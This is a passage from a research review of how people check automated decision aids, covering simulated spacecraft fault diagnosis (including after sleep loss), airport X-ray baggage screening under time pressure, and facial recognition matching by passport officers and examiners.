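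Dismukes and Berman found no correlation between flight length and the number of deviations. However, half of the flights lasted less than an hour and 20 minutes, and pilots change tasks often during a flight, so the result is weak evidence about time on task during a long night crossing. It is not evidence about sleep loss, which they did not analyse.

Dismukes and Berman suggest programming simulators with unexpected faults that a careful check should catch, to give pilots feedback. Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect of sleep loss by giving identical faults to rested and sleep-deprived crews and recording both the faults they missed and the correct settings they questioned. Comparing day flights with night flights would not isolate this effect, because traffic and workload also differ.

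## A simulated life-support plant: checking a computer's diagnosis when rested and when sleepless

An eye tracker can record where a pilot looks, but it is often unclear how much checking is enough in a cockpit. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied checking with a task for which researchers can determine this in advance. Participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part fails, an automated aid diagnoses the fault, and participants can check the diagnosis against instrument readings before ordering a repair.

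### When checking less is reasonable

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a fault because the aid gave no warning. Because complacency describes how a person checks and automation bias describes an error, either can occur without the other.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants watched for failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer failures than the others. When watching the automation was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently under both conditions, so the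 failures were evidently not too hard to see. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports the same problem in experts and novices, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it.

A missed failure doesn't prove that anyone checked too little, however. Someone with several jobs to do has good reason to spend little time on the machine that hardly ever goes wrong, and will then miss an occasional failure through bad luck. Let p be the chance that an aid's diagnosis is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss from following a wrong diagnosis, and t the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

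p × q × L > t

Suppose that a check takes 15 seconds and always reveals a wrong diagnosis, and that following a wrong diagnosis wastes 90 seconds. Checking saves time only if the aid is wrong more than once in six diagnoses. If following a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour instead, checking saves time if the aid is wrong more than once in 240.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. They proposed working out how an ideal operator would check, and calling people complacent only if their checking falls short of that.

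The ideal checking rate also changes if the aid becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment to estimate how large a loss of reliability must be before half the users report a change. In the experiment, 60 people used aids that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0%, 5% or 10% without warning. Until users notice a loss, they will go on checking at the rate that suited the aid's earlier reliability.

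### The readings needed and the readings opened

The Berlin simulation, called AutoCAMS, normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. Now and then a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. When this happens, a red alarm comes on, a clock starts counting the seconds, and the aid displays its diagnosis. The participant then chooses a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and if it is wrong, the fault remains and the alarm stays red.

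The instrument readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds, so the computer logs every reading each person opens. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. Checking for the simplest faults takes two readings, and others take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two control actions, because two different faults look alike until the operator intervenes.

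The main measure of checking is the share of these necessary readings that a participant opens between the alarm and the repair order. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking takes time away from these tasks.

This measure answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. The standard comes from the faults themselves, so a participant can score badly even if the aid never fails, or score well and still miss a failure. But the measure only defines a complete check, and doesn't establish how often one is worth making. In the main experiment the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, and the penalty for a wrong repair was mostly lost time, so a participant who cared only about saving time might reasonably have skipped some checks. However, the researchers had told participants that the aid was highly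 reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The loss from a wrong repair could also be far greater in a real spacecraft.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

For that experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The simplest only named the fault, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over nearly two hours, then misdiagnosed one.

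When the aid was right, participants who had it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for those working by hand. On the one fault it got wrong, 18 of the 42 participants with the aid (43%) followed it. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misdiagnosed that fault, so trained participants were capable of getting it right.

The three versions did not differ significantly in how many people they misled, but the most automated one changed how people checked. Its users settled on the correct repair in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other versions, although all three gave the same diagnosis. On the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but skipped the control actions needed to complete the check.

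One reason may be that confirming quickly saved them time. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, with nearly the same task, the most automated aid waited a fixed time before acting so that the user could veto it. Its users spent longer checking than users of a less automated aid, who had to do the repair themselves. Strong practice effects make that result hard to interpret, but with a fixed wait, users save no time by skipping the check.

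Pilots made the same kind of error in a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. An aid indicated whether ice had formed on the wings or on the tail. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

As the Berlin experiment went on, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than like complacency. One would expect people to check less and less as an aid keeps proving right, because each skipped check that does no harm makes the next one seem less necessary. But two hours is a short time compared with the months or years a plant operator might use the same aid.

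### Training with failures

All these participants had been told that the aid could be wrong. Several experiments tested whether seeing the aid fail also helps. In an early one with 24 participants, half saw wrong diagnoses during training and the rest were only told that they might occur. Those who had seen them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that this group did not look at the system any more often when the aid was silent, apparently because they had learned that it could name the wrong fault but not that it could miss one.

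Bahner and colleagues then ran training sessions in which the aid failed to report two of ten faults. Their results cover 23 students, about half of whom had this training. In quiet periods, the trained students opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the test, 18% of the trained students did not notice before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 80% of the others. The second time, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the others seem to have learned about as much from one unreported fault as they would have from the training.

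None of this protected either group against a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of the students accepted one, in nearly equal numbers from both groups, even though the aid had already missed two faults for students in both groups. How thoroughly they had checked earlier diagnoses was a better predictor. On the first nine faults, the students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who rejected it had opened 89%. An employer who wants to prepare operators for both missed faults and wrong diagnoses therefore has to include both in the training.

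In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how long the lesson of seeing a wrong diagnosis lasts. They divided 88 students into four groups, two of which saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave the wrong diagnosis used as the test. The table shows how many followed it.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
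|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early failure cut the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The numbers are small, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more person with an early failure had made the error. The number of correct diagnoses between the early failure and the later wrong diagnosis made no significant difference.

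The early failure also lowered participants' trust in the aid, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, they opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for participants who had not seen a failure. Operators' trust ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check an aid.

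The 2010 review is more pessimistic, stating that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support this for instructions, since every participant had received a warning, and also show that experiencing failures does not eliminate the error. But a reduction from 20% to 5%, if it holds up in larger groups, would easily justify staging one failure.

### Looking without taking it in

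The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 13% to 74% across these experiments, which used different versions of the simulation and different training. In each of the three larger counts, some of those people had opened every reading needed to refute the diagnosis. They made up about a fifth of the misled students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 5 of the 11 in the experiment with 88 students, and 11 of the 18 in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment.

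They may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, which in signal detection terms would mean their response criterion was too strict. Or they may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Giving them a reason to trust their own reading of the instruments would help only if they had registered that reading.

In the log, participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the numbers did not fit. Those who accepted it spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right, so they seem not to have noticed anything wrong.

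The experiment with 88 students tested this more directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers then asked what the readings had shown. Six of the 11 who accepted it had skipped necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not report them correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

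Four people are a small sample for a theory, and they may have misremembered, since someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct what the readings "must" have been. But the timings in the earlier experiment do not depend on memory, and they suggest the same thing. The error also resembles that of the pilot who glances at a wrongly set pressurisation selector and answers "Set".

A supervisor who audited checks from the computer log would have judged that those 11 participants had checked everything they needed to. Requiring everyone to open every reading would not have helped them, and telling them to look for longer might not have either, because the extra time was probably a result of noticing the contradiction. A more promising change would be to have operators write down the key readings before they see the diagnosis, for the same reason that a second checker should read a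 gauge before hearing a colleague's answer. These experiments did not test this change.

### After a night awake

In 2011 the Berlin group published an experiment on whether people check a diagnostic aid less when they are tired. Earlier research with a similar simulation suggested they might, because sleep-deprived operators had sampled less information and chosen less demanding ways of working. Accepting the aid's proposals without checking them would demand the least effort.

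Thirty-two engineering students did the task twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 in the morning to 2 in the afternoon. The other ran from 4 to 8 in the morning, when the students had been awake for 20 to 24 hours. Half of them did the day session first. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, late in the second session, so 16 students encountered it by day and 16 at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
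|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired participants checked more, and fewer of them followed the wrong diagnosis. The difference in checking is the firmer result because it compares the same people when rested and when tired. The difference in errors is based on eight people in all. It also compares students who first used the aid by day with students who first used it at night, and the two groups may have formed different habits in that first session.

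The two results are consistent. By day, the seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about 62% of the readings needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. Most of the daytime errors therefore seem to have come from skipped readings, and the students skipped fewer readings at night.

The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to make up for it. Other studies have found that people take fewer risks after a night without sleep. Clicking through readings may also have helped the students stay awake. These explanations all depend on conditions that a workplace may not provide. The students had missed one night's sleep and could feel the effects, but someone who has slept poorly for weeks may no longer notice them. The students also had a fairly light workload and no deadline for the check, so they could spend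 three more seconds on each fault. An airport screener working with an automated aid and a moving belt may not have that extra time.

The extra care also required effort, which the students rated higher at night, and it may have taken attention from other work. They took longer to click on the icon as the night went on, but they recorded the carbon dioxide level as punctually as by day. With the aid running, they still diagnosed more than 98% of faults correctly.

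For the last 40 minutes of each session, the researchers switched the aid off. Students whose aid had only named the fault did no worse at manual work at night than by day. Among the tired students, those who had gained most from automation had the most trouble without it. Their aid had also carried out the repairs, and once it was off they took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, although they had been equally fast at both times while it was running.

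## Airport baggage screening: inspecting X-ray images against the clock

Airport screeners work while passengers queue for their bags. For each X-ray image, the screener decides whether the bag is harmless or needs a second search, usually by hand. Prohibited items include guns, knives and explosives, as well as less obvious ones such as self-defence sprays. These items may lie behind other objects or at an awkward angle. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, many things also look very different on an X-ray than in reality.

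Screeners at busy checkpoints inspect each image for an average of three to five seconds, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019). In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), screeners at an international airport had up to 20 seconds per image but took less than four on average. The study's totals imply that they inspected about six or seven images a minute, so they spent less than half of the time inspecting.

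The time pressure on screeners comes more from waiting passengers than from a deadline on each image. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) cites field research in which screeners sped up when queues were long.

### What hurried searchers leave out

Experimenters usually create time pressure with a deadline. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for a gun or a knife in X-ray images, half of which contained one. Some participants had 5 seconds per image and others had 10. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants uncovered parts of it by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag a participant had searched before answering.

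Cutting the time limit from 10 seconds to 5 reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Hurried participants uncovered the images about 30% faster, but they still searched a smaller area on bags without a weapon. These bags take the longest because searchers can stop once they find a weapon but must otherwise decide when to give up. Participants with 10 seconds took about 6.5 seconds to clear a harmless bag correctly, so a 5-second limit would have cut many of those searches short.

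Under time pressure, sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, measured by dₐ, a variant of d′. The response criterion rose from −0.24 to −0.05, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon. That is doubtful because a stricter standard should have reduced false alarms, but hurried participants raised about four more per 100 harmless bags. As with Anna, the hurried inspector in the first section, the criterion may have risen only because sensitivity fell. The researchers also counted unanswered images as "no weapon", so some of the extra misses were probably unfinished checks.

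Time pressure also changed where people found weapons. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. Hurried participants found weapons there 4.8 percentage points more often than elsewhere, while unhurried participants did equally well everywhere. Searching the most likely place first makes sense when time is short, but it helps a smuggler who knows where screeners tend to look.

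These results do not show whether hurried people miss a weapon because they never look at it or because they look at it without recognising it. El Iskandarani and Riggs describe a 2009 experiment by Jason McCarley in which hurried participants looked at fewer places in X-ray images, and for less time, but recognised the target just as well once they looked at it. In El Iskandarani and Riggs's own experiment, students searched a virtual living room for household objects. Time pressure made them slower to find the target but quicker to confirm it. It also made them less accurate, though less so when they were rewarded for success. However, every room contained a target, so the students never had to decide when to stop searching a scene without one, as screeners do with nearly every bag.

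### Haste with an automated aid

Software can also analyse the image and tell the screener whether it has detected a threat. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) tested whether such an aid protects people from the effects of time pressure. Participants screened luggage images without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one, and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image.

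In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person looked at the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the other, participants inspected the image before seeing the advice and making a final decision, and time pressure harmed only those working without the aid. This may be because people who had already inspected the image could use the advice as a second opinion, whereas early advice affected how they searched. In both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

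In Rieger and Manzey's later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, participants searched for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of those with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when hurried and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly.

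This would explain why time pressure did no harm. A shorter deadline does not make the aid less accurate, so people who rely on it lose less accuracy when they are rushed. Relying on the aid also exposes them to automation bias when it is wrong. Participants also seem to have overruled good advice too often, because participant and aid together were less sensitive than the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

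Stephen Rice and David Keller reported a more favourable result in 2009. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. When hurried, they tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. People can't outperform an aid by simply obeying it, so those who did better must have added some useful judgement of their own.

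Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a similar benefit in a companion experiment, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, in which participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also reports greater reliance on an aid.

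The aid's reliability might help explain why the Berlin researchers found no benefit from haste. The aid in the 2021 experiment was right only 85% of the time, and participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little to gain by following it. But the two other studies used highly reliable aids and also found no improvement from haste. The difficulty of the search may also matter, since the 2013 follow-up found that haste helped less when targets were easy to find.

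Rieger and colleagues point to a third difference, which is that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure. Someone with five seconds can still form an opinion and may overrule the aid because of it, while someone with much less time may have little choice but to follow the aid. This seems the best explanation, but it needs a direct test, such as giving the same people the same aid and images with time limits of one, two and five seconds.

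### When following beats checking

Checking an aid helps when the person catches bad advice and hurts when the person overrules good advice. Let a be the share of cases in which the aid is right, c the share of its bad advice that the person catches, and o the share of its good advice that the person overrules. Checking produces fewer errors than following blindly when

(1 − a) × c > a × o

Suppose an unhurried screener catches 60% of bad advice and overrules 2% of good advice, while a hurried one catches 30% and overrules 5%. With these invented rates, 1,000 bags would produce the following numbers of errors:

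| What the screener does | Aid right on 95% of bags | Aid right on 70% of bags |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid every time | 50 | 300 |
| Checks without hurrying | 39 | 134 |
| Checks in a hurry | about 83 | 245 |

With the better aid, the hurried screener catches 15 of the aid's 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules it about 48 times, and so would make fewer errors by always following it. With the worse aid, even the hurried screener makes fewer errors by checking than by always following it. The two approaches produce equal numbers of errors when the aid is right about 86% of the time for the hurried screener, and about 97% for the unhurried one.

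A screener who cannot slow down should therefore follow an aid that is accurate enough, but only while it stays that accurate. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, perhaps after a faulty software update, someone who follows it blindly makes six times as many errors and has no way of noticing. Failures may also be concentrated in one type of bag. If the software cannot recognise a new type of weapon, its overall accuracy may hardly change, but anyone who always follows it will miss every weapon of that type.

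In the 2021 experiment, hurried participants were right 83.7% of the time, averaged over trials with and without the aid, and the aid alone was right 85% of the time. Always following the aid would have made hurried participants slightly more accurate, but it would have lowered unhurried participants' accuracy by more than five percentage points.

Those percentages also depend on half of the bags containing a weapon. The aid wrongly flagged 8 of every 30 harmless bags. At an airport, where almost every bag is harmless, following the aid would send more than a quarter of bags for a hand search. The professionals in Buser and colleagues' field study sent 11% or 12%. Counting all errors equally is also misleading, because an unnecessary search takes a few minutes, while a missed bomb could kill many people.

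### Rare targets

Real weapons are rare in baggage, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial baggage task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants' miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did.

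A stricter response criterion could produce an increase of that size without any loss of sensitivity. A searcher with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 0 misses about 7% of weapons and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless bags. If the criterion rises to 0.9, the searcher misses 27% of weapons and raises false alarms on less than 1% of harmless bags. Like Ben's strictness in the first section, this can be reasonable when targets are rare. In 1,000 bags containing ten weapons, the searcher would on average miss two more weapons but raise 58 fewer false alarms.

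Experiments with professionals support this explanation. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, varied how often targets appeared in a simulated screening task and found that this shifted trained screeners' criterion. They also found d′ less valid than dₐ, the variant used in the 2021 experiment. d′ assumes that the amount of evidence varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones. If it varies more among dangerous bags, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested the measures more directly by instructing security officers to change their response tendency.

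People can also give up sooner when threats are rare. After clearing hundreds of bags, a searcher may get into the habit of pressing "no threat" and do so before finishing the search. Wolfe and his colleagues tried forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither helped.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises tests of seven remedies, only one of which increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts made people more willing to report a target. In January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still described the effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, as hard to reduce.

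### Inserted test images

Many airports use a similar method during routine screening. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they detected it. Airports use these test images to make targets less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measure their performance.

It is not clear how much the method improves detection. In Buser and colleagues' field study, about 2.2% of the images were tests. That is far more often than screeners meet real bombs, but close to the 1% at which Wolfe's participants did badly. All the screeners saw test images, so the results cannot show how they would have performed without the tests. In breast screening, where rare targets cause a similar problem, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity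 over having two people screen each image. Test images could still make screeners more willing to flag bags, which would increase both hits and unnecessary searches.

The software records whether a screener detected each projected threat image, and *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) examines how well these records measure performance. The software may leave visible flaws around the inserted object, and if screeners can spot those flaws, their scores will overstate their ability to find real weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examines these flaws.

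Even if the scores rank screeners accurately, they do not show how often screeners miss real weapons. Screeners in the field studies missed about 13% to 15% of test images, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% comes from a news report on undercover tests of whole checkpoints at US airports, so the two figures measure different things. Still, the gap is too large to safely assume that screeners find 85% of real weapons.

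### How long to stay at the screen

European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a ten-minute break or changes task. Buser and colleagues think the limit comes from research on vigilance, in which people watching for simple signals often begin to miss more of them after about 15 minutes. Those experiments may be a poor guide to baggage screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a baggage image stays in view until the screener moves on.

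Simulations provide little evidence that screeners need to stop after 20 minutes. In the 2020 experiment, professionals screened for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not decline in either group, although the breaks reduced distress. Novices in a 2019 study by Alain Chavaillaz and colleagues also did equally well with long breaks, short breaks, or breaks whenever they wanted. But when professionals screened for four hours in a 2007 laboratory study by Kimberly Ghylin and colleagues, hits and false alarms both fell after the first hour. This suggests that the screeners became less willing to flag bags rather than less able to detect threats.

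In a four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 professional screeners work for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to roughly 20 minutes. The groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of test images, respectively. In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when images arrived quickly, which was true of only 15% of images. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez had found a similar pattern at another airport in 2016. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

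Fatigue is not the whole explanation, because the screeners in the 2023 study got faster, whereas tired people might be expected to slow down. They also sent fewer bags for a second search. Buser and colleagues favour Joshua Rubinstein's theory that people unconsciously save effort by shortening their searches, which also makes them report fewer targets.

The researchers suggest considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. That fits the screeners' own reports. On average, they found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and thought about 32 ideal. Their performance is weaker evidence for a fixed session of that length, because they could stop whenever they felt tired. The average session lasted only 35 minutes, and screeners who stayed for an hour probably felt able to. An airport that required everyone to stay might get worse results.

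Latscha and colleagues had far more data, with 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 professionals over two years. They included only sessions of 25 minutes or less, so the study cannot show how long a session should be. Within that range, the hit rate fell as sessions went on, and fell faster when images came quickly. The effect was small. In the researchers' model, a typical screener, who finds about 87% of the test images, loses about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra time at the screen.

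The same screeners worked both beside the X-ray machines and in a remote room. Their hit rate was 1.14 points higher in the remote room. They spent about 0.6 seconds longer there on images in which they missed the target, but they detected targets faster, so the improvement did not come simply from working more slowly. Latscha and colleagues suggest that screeners may have been more willing to send a bag for a second search when no passengers were in sight. Noise and lighting also differed between the two locations, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the queue.

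These effects are much smaller than the nine-point drop in hit rate in the 2021 experiment, but the conditions are hard to compare. The novices had a fixed deadline and had to uncover each image with a mouse, while the practised professionals saw the whole image and could take longer over a doubtful bag. The professionals normally took less than four seconds per image, which would have counted as severe time pressure for the novices. The laboratory results therefore suggest what kinds of error haste causes, but they cannot be used to estimate how often working screeners make them.

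Hit rates varied far more between screeners than between working conditions. Latscha and colleagues' model implies that a screener one standard deviation below average finds about 80% of the test images, and a screener one standard deviation above average finds about 92%. The researchers conclude that better selection and training would raise the hit rate more than moving everyone to a quiet room. But the airport's system did not record false alarms, so some screeners may have scored high simply by sending more bags for a second search. Selecting staff by hit rate alone might therefore lengthen queues without improving the airport's ability to tell threats from harmless items.

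## Facial recognition: confirming a computer's match

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Organisations use it for two tasks, and the human check differs between them. In the first, the software compares a person's face with the photograph on one document, such as a traveller's passport, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A border officer may then have to confirm or overrule the result. In the second, the software compares one picture with every face in a database and returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces. A passport clerk or a detective must then decide whether any of them is the right person.

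People make many mistakes when they compare faces, even though they can see all the evidence, unlike in an X-ray image, where a laptop may hide a knife.

### Strangers' faces

People easily recognise faces they know, which may be why they expect to be good at comparing strangers' faces. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, by Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher, the average person gets 20% to 30% of such comparisons wrong, even in favourable laboratory conditions.

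Professionals may be no better. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) sent 34 students to the desks of 30 passport officers in Sydney. The officers saw a photograph of each student or of a similar-looking one, and had ten seconds to decide whether it was valid. They rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

The test was easier than real work. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each "impostor" from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a document whose owner resembles him.

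When the researchers returned two years later with new photographs of the students, officers and a comparison group of students correctly identified only 71% of same-person pairs but 89% of different-person pairs. The officers took much longer to answer than the students but were no more accurate overall. The officers also scored no better than the public on a standard test, and those with long service did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

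Some officers made no errors while others scored below 70%, so choosing staff by ability would help. *Super‐recognizers* estimates that hiring people who score at least one standard deviation above average could cut errors from 25% to 17%.

### Examiners and their need for time

Facial examiners, who compare faces in detail for fraud cases and criminal trials, perform better than novices. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) report results from a professional test with 20 difficult pairs of faces. They measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Sixteen examiners scored 91% and 106 novices scored 76%. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair.

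Examiners seem to need much of that time. In an earlier test, they did better than students with 30 seconds to view each pair of faces, but not with two. They compare faces feature by feature, and two seconds is too short for that. Hua and her colleagues cite a reported target of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control, which has to cover everything the officer does. An airport that trained its officers as examiners but kept its queues moving at the same speed might gain little.

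Super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for faces, can work much faster. They scored 88% on the professional test, about as well as the examiners, and took an average of 1.1 hours. But almost a third of their errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of that kind. They also answered "inconclusive" for 9% of pairs, while the super-recognisers almost never did.

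### A first answer and a second opinion

Hua and her colleagues tested what happens when hurried people also receive advice from software. They recruited 129 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. A third of the pairs appeared for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the software's answer, and gave a final one. The software was simulated and gave the right answer for 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this accuracy rate in advance.

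The first-answer figures below are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The last column shows the drop in accuracy from first to final answers as a share of first-answer accuracy.

| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Switched between "same" and "different" | Drop in accuracy when software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
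| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

When the software was right, participants' accuracy rose from about 67% before they saw its advice to 83% afterward. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 44% to 27%. These figures are estimates from the published counts. The pairs that the software got wrong were also hard for people, who scored below chance on them even before they saw the advice.

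Nearly all participants' changes of mind were towards the software's answer. Participants who disagreed with the software switched about 49% of the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling when to switch. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always agreed with it. They fell short of that mainly because they kept so many of their own wrong first answers. People who were guessing switched much more often than people who felt certain, but they switched about as readily when the software was wrong as when it was right.

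The advice improved accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with two seconds of viewing and 12.2 with ten, a statistically significant difference. The gain seems to have been larger with two seconds because hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers, so they had more reasons to switch. Time pressure does not seem to have made them much more deferential, although it appeared to in some of the X-ray experiments. By a rough calculation, participants switched to the advised answer in 46% to 50% of disagreements at all three viewing times.

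Hua and her colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the software's errors. The drop in accuracy was larger at two seconds than at ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The design has other limitations. The faces were no longer on the screen when the advice appeared, so participants, unlike border officers, could not look again and had to weigh the advice against their memory of the faces and how confident they felt. The errors were also artificial, since the real software behind the simulation had judged all 78 pairs correctly and the researchers reversed its answer for six of the closest calls. In an earlier preregistered experiment with an easier set of faces, they had found the same pattern but no significant effects, despite a large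 sample. They think participants did so well unaided that the software had little room to help.

Bad advice can mislead people even when they can see the faces themselves. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled on screen, for example as the same person. In all three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong.

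### Lists of lookalikes

Candidate lists are considerably harder to check than pairs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real Australian passport photographs and the kind of commercial software the passport office used to detect people applying under a second name. The software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with the applicant's previous passport photograph. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide the applicant was absent.

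| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
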